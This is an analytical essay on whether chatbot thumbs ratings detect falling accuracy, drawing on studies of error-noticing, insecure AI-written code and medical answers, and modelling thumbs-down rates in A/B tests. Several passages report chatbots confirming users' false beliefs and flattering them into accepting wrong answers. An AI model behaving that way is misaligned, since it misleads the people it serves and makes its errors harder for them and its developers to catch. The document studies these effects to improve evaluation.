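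Factual errors may have had only a small effect on quality scores because the people giving the scores didn't notice them, rather than because they didn't care about facts. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors and a different group gave the scores. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had just checked for errors, and these scores were more strongly related to almost every kind of error. Checking may have made people feel that they ought to be consistent, but the simplest explanation is that people give errors more weight once they have seen them.

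### What happens when the error comes out

Confidence can hurt a source's credibility once people learn that it made a mistake. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues published experiments on how people judge witnesses. Confident witnesses usually seem more credible than hesitant ones. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, she lost more credibility if she had been confident about it, and could end up seeming less credible than a hesitant witness who had made the same mistake. The researchers concluded that people care whether a source's confidence matches its accuracy. Until an error comes to light, people have little way of judging that, so they go by confidence alone.

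Warren and colleagues tested something similar in their experiment, in which 5,151 people judged screenshots of chatbot answers. Some screenshots had a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that suggested how far sources agreed. The researchers assigned these signals at random, so high confidence was no more common on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. The gap in ratings between correct and incorrect answers was about the same size, so the random signals affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

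Other screenshots had icons representing sources, or no signal at all. The type of signal slightly affected people's first impressions. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer detectably affected their trust in the chatbot or their overall impression of it.

Misplaced confidence carried a small penalty. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues found that it fell most sharply when a high-confidence answer proved wrong. But a signal that raises trust at first gives it further to fall, so these results don't show that a confident chatbot ends up less trusted than a hesitant one, as can happen with witnesses. In interviews before the experiment, a 17-year-old said he would be "very mad" at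 a confident wrong answer and would probably stop using AI, though people's predictions about their own behaviour are not very reliable.

The participants' overall impression of the chatbot is the measure most like a thumbs rating. Before they learned whether the answers were correct, their impressions after correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations. Afterwards, the difference was 2.4. The second figure probably overstates the difference in ordinary use, because the question reminded people whether the answer had been right or wrong. Even a quarter of that difference would be about five times the first figure.

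Whether this affects ratings depends on how many errors users discover before rating an answer. Among participants who had seen a confidence signal, learning that the answer was wrong lowered their overall impression by 1.85 points on a five-point scale. If users discovered only one in ten wrong answers before rating them, the average impression of wrong answers would fall by less than 0.2 points.

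Users can discover errors on their own, and some are suspicious from the start. Participants in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers about 0.16 standard deviations less accurate than gardening or physics answers, and trusted them less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, many participants checked the answers even when the interface gave no sign of uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. However, the prominent links and search tools may have encouraged them to check, and other participants wrote comments such as "I trusted the AI".

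Users' suspicion makes ratings a better check on accuracy only if it lowers ratings of wrong answers more than ratings of correct ones. Warren and colleagues found no sign of this in the analysis of screenshots with confidence signals. Participants rated medical answers lower, but the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers was not detectably larger for medicine than for other topics. Both medical answers ended by advising the reader to consult a professional, which may have added to participants' general caution. A company with similar users would see consistently lower ratings on medical questions, and those ratings would not necessarily fall further if the medical answers got worse.

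Knowing the subject helps users judge answers more than being suspicious does. The Purdue programmers missed many errors, but accuracy seems to have affected their choices. Experts who use chatbots for their own work may do better still, although they presumably ask fewer questions they already know the answer to.

Everyone else has to check an answer to discover an error, and people need a reason to check. In the survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, the most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. About 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. To the extent that they do, a confident tone both makes a wrong answer more believable and removes the reason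 to look it up. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Respondents may also overestimate how many errors they catch. About 81% said they had seen a false or inaccurate chatbot answer in the past 30 days, and about 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could judge accuracy. But they could report only the errors they had noticed, and users who miss most errors can be as confident as those who catch them all.

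On this evidence, most of the good ratings for confident wrong answers probably depend on users not noticing the error. When people in the screenshot experiment learned that an answer was wrong, their opinion of the chatbot fell sharply, however confident it had sounded. The main evidence that people don't mind errors comes from participants who had nothing at stake and no correct option to choose. Some users of live products surely don't mind errors, especially when they are chatting for fun, but nobody seems to have measured how often users give a thumbs-up to an answer that they know is wrong and that matters to them.

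## Which errors do users notice, and which stay invisible?

Whether a user notices an error depends partly on what she knows and partly on whether the error gives her a reason to doubt the answer.

In a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries, 49% asked for truthfulness when describing in their own words how an AI model should behave, far more than asked for any other quality. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, then examined 50 randomly chosen conversations from the same project. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 answers contained factual claims. Nine of the 12 had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

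Nine out of 12 is a very rough error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%, and the models are now several years old. The researchers spent at most 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source by then, so some of the claims counted as errors may have been true. Two users' bad choices also don't show that people generally favour the worse answer.

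Most of the mistakes were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. One answer understated how often pregnancy is fatal in the United States. Some of the wrong statistics also appeared in reputable sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, so even a user who looked them up might have found them confirmed. One user did catch a model making things up, but that user was an expert on Italian comics and had set out to test it.

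### Sorting errors by what would reveal them

Users can notice some errors by reading the answer or trying it. They notice others only if they check a detail, such as a link, a book title or the name of a function. The rest give no cue, because the answer reads and works like a correct one. Insecure code can run perfectly, as Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* A wrong name can also fit a question as well as the right one, as some of the wrong answers did that Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used in *The Decision to Verify*.

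The first two columns of the table below are based on reasoning, although several of the examples come from studies. The last column gives the evidence on whether users notice. "Measured" means researchers counted how people responded to this kind of error, "one case" means they described a single instance, and "reasoning" means the entry is not based on measurement.

| What would reveal it | Kind of error | Example | Do users notice? |
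|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | Code that does not run | A missing bracket stops the program | Reasoning: the computer reports it at once |
| The answer itself | Garbled text | A sentence dissolves into stray symbols | Reasoning: anyone who reads it can see it |
| The answer itself | Self-contradiction | Brazil has over two-thirds of South America's people, with 213 million out of 430 million | Measured: people rejected 30% of such answers, against 17% of wrong answers with consistent explanations (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) |
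| The answer itself | A mistake about something the user knows | An invented detail about Italian comics | One case: an expert caught it (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) |
| A check | Invented citation | A made-up book by a real author | Reasoning: the user would have to search for the book |
| A check | Wrong library or function | Code that relies on a library whose documentation warns that it is insecure | Measured: on a task where this was common, 1 of 33 people with an AI assistant wrote fully secure code (Perry and colleagues) |
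| A check | Misreported source | A linked page contradicts the answer | Measured: when the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time and others 24% (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) |
| No cue | Omission | Encryption code leaves out the tag that would expose tampering | One case: a participant assumed the tag was unnecessary (Perry and colleagues) |
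| No cue | Slightly wrong number | A death rate is a little too low | Reasoning: both figures look equally plausible |
| No cue | Swapped name | Asian elephants appear in place of bottlenose dolphins | Reasoning: either animal fits the question |
| No cue | Reversed cause | Air under the skin causes a collapsed lung (it is usually the other way round) | Reasoning: both versions sound medical |
| No cue | Outdated rule or fact | Suriname still has the most forest per person, after Guyana has overtaken it | Reasoning: the answer was once right |
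| No cue | Overgeneralised summary | A trial in older men becomes a finding about everyone | Reasoning: the user would have to read the trial |
| No cue | Insecure code that works | A login page lets an attacker in | Measured: on one task, 36% of people with an AI assistant handed in code that worked but was insecure (Perry and colleagues) |

Which errors get noticed depends on the user. A doctor may spot a medical answer that reverses cause and effect as quickly as anyone else spots garbled text, and a user who happens to check the right detail can find an error that nothing in the answer hinted at.

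### Code that works and advice that sounds right

Programmers can run code to check it, which seems to protect them unusually well against errors, but running it tests only the cases they try. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that involved security. They randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, while the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

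On the encryption task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code that encrypted and decrypted messages correctly but was insecure, compared with 7% of the people without it. Another task was to write a function that opens files only from one folder. On that task, 30% of the people with the assistant and 7% of the others wrote code that opened the right files but didn't block access to files outside the folder. The assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the folder's name. A path can begin with that name and still lead outside the folder, but someone who tests the function on an ordinary file won't see the problem.

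The most quoted result is less certain. In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that put a user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker insert commands of their own (SQL injection). The paper's text reports that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code with this flaw. But the paper's results table implies 21% for the second group, or three people instead of one, and with three the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all five tasks, after the researchers adjusted for programming experience and security training, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

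Even so, on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs, although they wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. The instructions described the problems as "security-related", so participants knew the tasks were about security. One participant fixed an error message, wrote some tests, saw the code pass them and handed in an insecure solution. This person would have had good reason to give the assistant a positive rating.

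Codex is long obsolete, so the percentages are out of date. The reason people missed the flaws is less dated, because testing whether code works still doesn't show whether it is safe.

Most medical advice gives users even less to test. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and 44% fell into a "low accuracy" group. Members of the public then rated a mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers without knowing which was which.

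Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. A separate group of 98 people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, yet they were fairly sure of their guesses whether right or wrong.

In one question in the paper, someone with air trapped under the skin asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. The model's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A patient could easily take that as a careful answer, because it expresses doubt about how well the operation works. But it doesn't tell them that this is the wrong operation, which was the doctor's objection.

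The study's result may look worse than it is, for two reasons. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes", so some of these answers may have been merely doubtful. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison, since some were garbled or curt and participants found the AI answers easier to understand. Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors', which suggests that they may have noticed some of the difference in quality. But a low-accuracy answer rated the same as a doctor's is unlikely to stand out on a dashboard of user ratings.

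### Contradictions and links

A contradiction should be among the easiest errors to catch, because everything the reader needs is on the screen. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gives some idea of how often people catch one. In its controlled experiment, participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

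Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. The researchers expected most people to be able to notice this. Yet participants gave the same wrong answer as Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. They also rated the self-contradicting explanations 5.13 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, well above the middle of the scale.

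The remaining 30.3% probably includes participants who rejected Theta's answer because they had a different hunch, so it isn't the rate at which people noticed errors. When Theta was right but gave no explanation or links, participants still disagreed with it 32.8% of the time, though there was no error to notice. The researchers had also picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Comparing consistent and inconsistent explanations is more useful than either figure alone, but there were only three contradictions, which arose by accident and may have differed from the other explanations in other ways.

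Links helped in a similar, modest way. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time if there were no links and 68.2% if there were. With an explanation, the figures were 82.8% and 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them.

People were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong. When there was no explanation, they opened one for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of correct ones. Wrong answers evidently didn't seem to need checking any more than correct ones did.

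The experiment also had participants score how well answers were justified, which is close to a user rating. When answers had an explanation but no links, correct ones scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong ones 5.51. With links added, correct answers scored 5.99 and wrong ones 5.44. Ratings may therefore reflect accuracy slightly better when a company offers good links. Among answers with links, wrong ones scored 4.08 when participants had opened a link and 4.87 when they hadn't. The difference was smaller for correct answers, which scored 5.04 and 5.29. Some participants may have opened a link because they already doubted the answer, so opening it may not explain the whole difference.

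Theta's links were also better than many real ones. They led to existing, relevant pages with mostly accurate information, whereas many of the citations that Liu and colleagues checked did not support the sentences they were attached to.

### Who checks, and who notices

In the experiment with Theta, some people opened links on every question and many never did. Yazan and colleagues studied this difference by having 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that got three right and three wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a web search button or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

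Eighty-two participants opened an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Together, these two groups were nearly three-quarters of the participants. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website, consulted another AI tool or sent the chatbot a message. But they opened websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. The researchers conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user.

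The noticing rate n therefore depends on a product's users as well as its errors. Two companies could serve the same model with the same mistakes and see different values of n because one attracts more people who look things up. The experiment probably overstates how many people look things up, since it put a search button on every page and paid participants extra for answering questions.

Even those who checked did not always benefit. Opening ordinary websites had no detectable effect on accuracy, whereas consulting other AI tools was associated with slightly more correct answers. This may be because the researchers took the wrong options from misleading search results, so a quick search could lead people to another wrong answer.

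Trust affected the results in both directions. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more often right when the chatbot was right and more often wrong when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern. They escaped more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. A general attitude of trust or suspicion evidently can't replace knowing which answers to doubt. (The researchers asked about trust only at the end, so what happened during the experiment may have influenced it.)

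Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm tone, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. According to the researchers' statistical model, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would go along with a wrong answer, but it had no detectable effect on how often people got those questions right. Both can be true because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people checked. The increase in wrong answers accepted is suggestive, and the researchers ran enough comparisons that one like it could turn up by chance. If it holds, a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier could lower n without changing any facts in its answers.

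Expertise should help users notice errors, and several studies suggest that it does. *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026) describes one example, a chatbot that explained car insurance contracts in Quebec. It used OpenAI's o3 model and searched a collection of documents before answering. Over 30 days, 154 students and employees of Laval University tried it. About 82% of its 3,759 answers counted as positive and less than 3% as negative.

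Yet some participants reported serious mistakes, and the researchers say these participants were the more knowledgeable ones. One found that the chatbot had invented an exclusion in the province's standard car insurance form. Another noticed that it was referring to a different and very rare contract. A third received two contradictory answers to the same question and said that relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision. Participants who knew less about insurance were significantly more satisfied with the chatbot, though they did not trust it more. They may have had more to gain from a plain explanation, but they were also less able to recognise that an exclusion was invented.

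The study can't provide a value for n because the researchers did not measure how many of the 3,759 answers were wrong. It is also unclear what the 82% represents. The paper's text describes these figures as like and dislike ratings, but the table caption describes them as results of sentiment analysis, in which software classifies the tone of messages. Sentiment analysis seems more likely, because if the figures were ratings, participants would have rated about 85% of answers, whereas users of Google's coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns.

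The study of insecure code also offers some support. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 6.7% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 25.3% for those without. The gap was similar on the encryption task, but on the other three tasks the two groups copied about equally often. People who had never taken a security class also wrote somewhat less secure code overall.

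The Purdue study, however, found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, and its small size may not be the only reason. It helps to know the particular fact that the chatbot got wrong, as the comics expert and the people who spotted the invented exclusion probably did. Someone with a general knowledge of the subject may not know it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who called themselves familiar with a topic were *more* likely to accept a wrong answer about it and less likely to find the right one, perhaps because familiarity made the wrong answer sound right. Participants who understood more AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong.

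### Do better models leave subtler errors?

The Purdue results suggested that if newer models make fewer obvious errors, users may notice a smaller share of those that remain.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared older models with successors that were larger or that developers had trained further, including with human feedback. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but even the newer ones had no range of easy questions on which users could count on either a correct answer or an error they would spot. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the newer models tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions they might have avoided. This makes failures harder to notice, because users can see when a chatbot has avoided a question.

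Wout Schellaert said in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the paper, that user supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect results at different levels of difficulty. In a supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models from later in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and all the models involved are now old. The results also can't show how often a current model avoids a question it can't answer.

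More recent evidence comes from Yazan and colleagues, who struggled to find questions for their experiment. They had planned to use questions from a public collection for which users had labelled the answers of two competing models as bad, but current models answered most of them correctly. One question that still caused trouble asked which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but the web contained many reports of similar investments, such as ones made in the right year by the wrong sort of company. Chatbots often gave one of these as the answer.

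The researchers wrote the other five questions to exploit the same weakness. One was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills far more people but is not a single animal. Another was which country has the most forest per person, and the wrong answer was French Guiana, which is not a country. These answers are close to the truth but fail on one detail that a hurried reader could overlook as easily as the chatbot did. Because the researchers deliberately looked for such questions, these examples can't show what share of a current model's errors are like this. The Quebec chatbot, which used a model from 2025, made an error just as hard for a layperson to notice when it invented an exclusion in an otherwise ordinary contract.

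There is also reason to expect the change, because developers can most easily fix the errors that software can detect and users complain about, such as crashes, garbled text and broken links. A coding assistant that runs its code before showing it will remove many of the errors that a programmer would have noticed in seconds, but far fewer security flaws unless someone has told it to test for them.

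Suppose an old model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and users notice half of the errors, so they see 10 and miss 10. A new model gets only 10 wrong, but its errors are subtler and users notice a fifth of them, so they see 2 and miss 8. Total errors have fallen by 50% and missed errors by only 20%, but the errors users see have fallen by 80%, so the new model seems to them a bigger improvement than it is.

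Users who rarely see an error may check less, which would lower n further. Beauchemin and Khoury warn that people who over-trust a generally helpful system may be vulnerable to its rare but critical failures. Yazan and colleagues observed that some people check every answer, which suggests that this would not affect everyone. But their experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, and months of correct answers could make even careful users check less.

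Good links like Theta's could raise n again. The claim that the remaining errors are harder to notice is a reasonable inference from a few examples, but the size of the change is unknown. To test the claim and measure the change, researchers would have to show similar users the errors of an old and a new model on the same kinds of questions and count how many they catch.

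## Can a thumbs-down rate register a fall in accuracy?

A company that watches its thumbs-down rate is relying on the rate to rise when answers get worse. Sometimes it will, and a little algebra shows when. The calculation has to include more than the errors users notice, because they also give thumbs-downs to correct answers and to wrong answers that they believe.

### A formula for the thumbs-down rate

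Let D be the number of thumbs-downs per answer. It depends on five quantities:

- e, the error rate, is the share of answers that are wrong.
- n is the noticing rate, the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong.
- r is the chance that a user gives a thumbs-down to an error she has noticed.
- u is the chance that she gives one to an error she has not noticed.
- c is the chance that she gives one to a correct answer.

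Together they give:

D = e × [n × r + (1 − n) × u] + (1 − e) × c

The part in square brackets is the average chance of a thumbs-down on a wrong answer. Users notice the error in a fraction n of wrong answers and give a thumbs-down to a fraction r of those, while they miss the error in the rest and give a thumbs-down to a fraction u of them. The last term adds the thumbs-downs on correct answers, which users may dislike because they are too long, preachy or unwelcome. Users can dislike a wrong answer for the same reasons without noticing the error.

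Suppose the error rate changes and everything else stays the same. Every additional wrong answer takes the place of a correct one, so:

change in D = change in e × [n × r + (1 − n) × u − c]

The bracket now compares the average chance of a thumbs-down on a wrong answer with the chance on a correct one. As errors rise, D rises if wrong answers get thumbs-downs more often than correct ones, and falls if they get them less often. If both get them equally often, D stays flat however many answers the company collects.

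Users who don't notice an error will probably react to the answer much as they would to a correct one, so a reasonable starting assumption is that u = c. The formula then becomes D = c + e × n × (r − c). The error rate and the noticing rate appear only as the product e × n, the share of all answers that users recognise as wrong. A model that makes few errors can therefore have the same thumbs-down rate as one that makes many errors that users rarely notice.

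### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a new version of a chatbot gets 12% of answers wrong, up from 10% for the old version, so users receive a fifth more wrong answers. Users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the errors they notice (r) and 0.3% of correct answers (c). In the first three rows of the table, they also give a thumbs-down to 0.3% of the errors they miss (u).

| Noticing rate n | u | D with 10% errors | D with 12% errors | Change in percentage points | Answers needed per version |
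|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.4020% | 0.4224% | +0.0204 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.3170% | 0.3204% | +0.0034 | 43 million |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3000% | 0.3000% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2990% | 0.2988% | −0.0002 | 12 billion |

A noticing rate of 0.6 is close to the rate for the Purdue programmers when researchers asked them to find the wrong answer, and 0.1 is close to that of the crowdworkers shown assertive answers. There is much less evidence about r. In the logs of Google's coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied, users wrote a recognisably positive or negative message after roughly 2,900 answers. Only 32 of those answers, about 1%, also had a thumbs rating, so 2% may be a little high for r.

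The last column of the table is for an A/B test with conventional standards. If the two versions had the same thumbs-down rate, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If they differed by the amount shown, it would detect this 80% of the time. The number of answers needed per version is approximately:

7.85 × [D₁ × (1 − D₁) + D₂ × (1 − D₂)] ÷ (D₂ − D₁)²

D₁ and D₂ are the thumbs-down rates of the old and new versions. The formula divides by the square of the difference between them, so detecting a small difference takes far more answers than detecting a large one. When n falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the difference shrinks to a sixth of its size and the test needs about 28 times as many answers.

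A company would need somewhat larger samples than these, which are calculated as if every answer were independent. In the Google logs, about 200 rated answers came from only about 120 conversations, and someone who has just rated one answer is presumably more likely to rate the next.

The signal is weak mainly because users give most thumbs-downs for reasons other than errors. In the example, when 10% of answers are wrong and users notice a tenth of those errors (n = 0.1), 85% of thumbs-downs are on correct answers and only 6% are on errors that users noticed. Even when n is 0.6, two-thirds are on correct answers.

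### When more errors bring fewer thumbs-downs

In the last row of the table, users are less likely to give a thumbs-down to an error they missed than to a correct answer. This could happen if wrong answers are more pleasing, as the later tax date might be to the designer.

D then rises only if users notice enough errors, meaning that n is greater than (c − u) ÷ (r − u), which is about 0.105 in the example. With n at 0.1, D falls as errors increase, but a test would need 12 billion answers per version to detect the fall, so in practice the company would see no change. If users noticed no errors, D would fall from 0.280% to 0.276%. That fall is slightly larger than the rise in the second row, and a company with enough traffic could mistake it for an improvement.

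Ratings of Claude provide some evidence that people can be unusually pleased with answers that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to check a sample of more than 500,000 interactions, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, for signs that a conversation had led the user to adopt a false belief or act against their own values. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The share was much lower when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

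One would expect this pattern if ratings depend on whether users realise that something went wrong, but it doesn't establish that u is lower than c. The researchers measured the share of ratings that were positive, which can rise when users give more thumbs-ups, even if the number of thumbs-downs stays the same. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the false beliefs included conspiracy theories and imagined surveillance, often ones that users had brought to the chatbot and wanted it to confirm, whereas someone who gets a wrong tax date has much less invested in it.

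A fall in the noticing rate could more easily make the thumbs-down rate drop when accuracy falls, and it doesn't require anyone to prefer wrong answers. Suppose u = c again, and the new version makes more errors but subtler ones, so that e rises from 10% to 12% while n falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Users still recognise 6% of answers as wrong, and D doesn't change. If n falls to 0.4 instead, D drops from 0.402% to 0.382%, and a test with about 1.5 million answers per version would probably detect the difference and favour the less accurate version.

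### Plenty of traffic, but many possible causes

For the largest chatbots, even 43 million answers per version is not many. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If each message got one answer, ChatGPT produced enough answers for both versions in under an hour. At that volume, a company that showed each version to only 1% of users would need less than two days.

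ChatGPT's users probably give fewer thumbs-downs than the example assumes. A one-in-10,000 sample of a year's conversations contained about 60,000 rated answers that the user followed with another message. Compared with the total number of messages, this suggests very roughly one rating per 750 messages, although the count leaves out ratings of the last answer in a conversation. Of these ratings, 14% were negative, so there was about one thumbs-down per 5,000 messages, compared with about one per 300 answers in the example. If r, u and c were all lower by the same factor, the test with n at 0.1 would need about 700 million answers per version, or a little over half a day of ChatGPT's traffic for both versions together.

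A small company with 100,000 answers a day, divided equally between two versions, would need a month to detect the regression at a noticing rate of 0.6. At 0.1 it would need more than two years, and it would surely have replaced both versions by then.

A large company has the harder problem of working out why the rate changed. With n at 0.1, a drop of about 1.1% in both u and c would cancel out the rise from the additional errors. Users would then give just under 297 thumbs-downs per 100,000 correct or believed answers, instead of 300. A slightly friendlier tone, faster responses or tidier formatting could easily have an effect of that size. With n at 0.6, u and c would have to fall by 7.3%, so the rise is harder to mask, as well as easier to detect, when users notice more errors.

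A randomized A/B test can show that a new version caused a difference in ratings, but it can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the new version may also differ from the old one in tone, length and speed. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a team that ran an A/B test for every model update, mainly to evaluate engagement, and tracked response length, preachy tone, poor formatting and unnecessary refusals. Such measurements can reveal that a new version is less preachy. To subtract the effect of that change from the thumbs-down rate, the company would also have to know how much it affects ratings, to within a fraction of a percent.

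#### Changes in what people ask

Users also change what they ask about, which affects any comparison over time. According to Chatterji and colleagues, technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and writing fell from 36% to 24%.

Suppose, for illustration, that users give thumbs-downs to 0.6% of technical answers and 0.3% of all others. The decline in technical questions alone would then lower the overall rate from 0.336% to 0.315%. This drop is about as large as the rise from the extra errors if n is 0.6, and six times as large as the rise if n is 0.1. A company's thumbs-down rate could therefore fall over the year even if accuracy fell on every topic.

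An A/B test largely avoids distortion from a changing mix of questions because both groups start with similar ones. Comparing ratings within each topic also helps if the topics are narrow enough. "Technical help" covers both a missing bracket and an insecure login page, and users notice those errors at very different rates.

#### Changes in who rates

Ratings alone cannot show what share of users were satisfied, because most users never rate an answer and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Of the 60,000 ChatGPT ratings, 86% were thumbs-ups. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, 86% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate, about 95% were satisfied, and if satisfied users were three times as likely to rate, only about 67% were.

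Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested whether statistics could correct for users rating some answers more often than others. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for quality, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. By GPT-4's scores, 62.5% of the answers were good, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive.

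Their most successful method estimated that 54.8% of the answers were good, with a range of 37.6% to 72.0%. It needed outside assumptions about how often satisfied users leave ratings and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Without firm assumptions of this kind, their statistical models missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. For each topic, the data provide only two numbers, the total ratings and the positive ratings, but there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers, the chance that a satisfied user will rate, and the chance that a dissatisfied user will. The thumbs-down rate, D, has a worse version of this problem because it is one number that depends on five unknowns.

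The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every simulated rating matched the true quality of the answer, so no user ever gave a thumbs-up to a wrong answer she believed. The method corrects for people who don't rate, and it can't recover errors that the raters themselves missed. (Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, also cite a real product where 34% of ratings were positive but the corrected quality estimate was 83%. Both figures come from the company's own earlier publication.)

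However, a company can detect a fall in quality without knowing the true level. If the same kinds of people rate both versions in an A/B test, most of the bias affects both equally and cancels out. The bias becomes a problem when the new version changes who rates, or when the company compares ratings from different months.

The Claude ratings are an example of how hard a trend can be to interpret. Conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs or decisions made up a growing share of the rated sample, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released at about that time, so they were an obvious possible explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that the rates had also risen within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics could not fully explain the increase. But they couldn't separate the effect of changes in the models from that of changes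 in users, who might have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. Improving models might also have contributed by making fewer basic mistakes. Users who used to complain about those mistakes would then rate less often, so other conversations would make up more of the sample.

Dashboards that report thumbs-downs as a share of *ratings* have another weakness, because thumbs-ups also affect that share. If 14% of ratings are thumbs-downs and a warmer tone brings in 10% more thumbs-ups, the share falls to about 13% even if the number of thumbs-downs stays the same.

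### Do users' messages tell companies more?

Developers using Google's coding assistant, Cider Chat, complained in words far more often than they pressed the thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues studied about 6,300 conversations, or about 36,000 turns, from 372 of these developers over nine weeks in spring 2025.

The researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the tone of each follow-up message from extremely negative to extremely positive, and used the rating as feedback on the previous answer. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they had a model extract the developer's own words and rated those instead. They found positive or negative wording in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The labels were reasonably accurate, matching those of two human readers 75% of the time. On the 32 turns with both kinds of feedback,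 the labels matched the thumbs ratings more often than chance would explain. Developers who wrote more negative messages were also slightly less likely to keep using the assistant (a correlation of only 0.15).

A test needs far fewer answers when users give feedback more often. Suppose users complain in words 20 times as often as they press the thumbs-down in the worked example. They would then complain about 40% of the errors they notice and 6% of all other answers, for a total close to the 7% of turns with negative wording in Cider Chat. With n at 0.1, a test would need about 2 million answers per version, down from 43 million.

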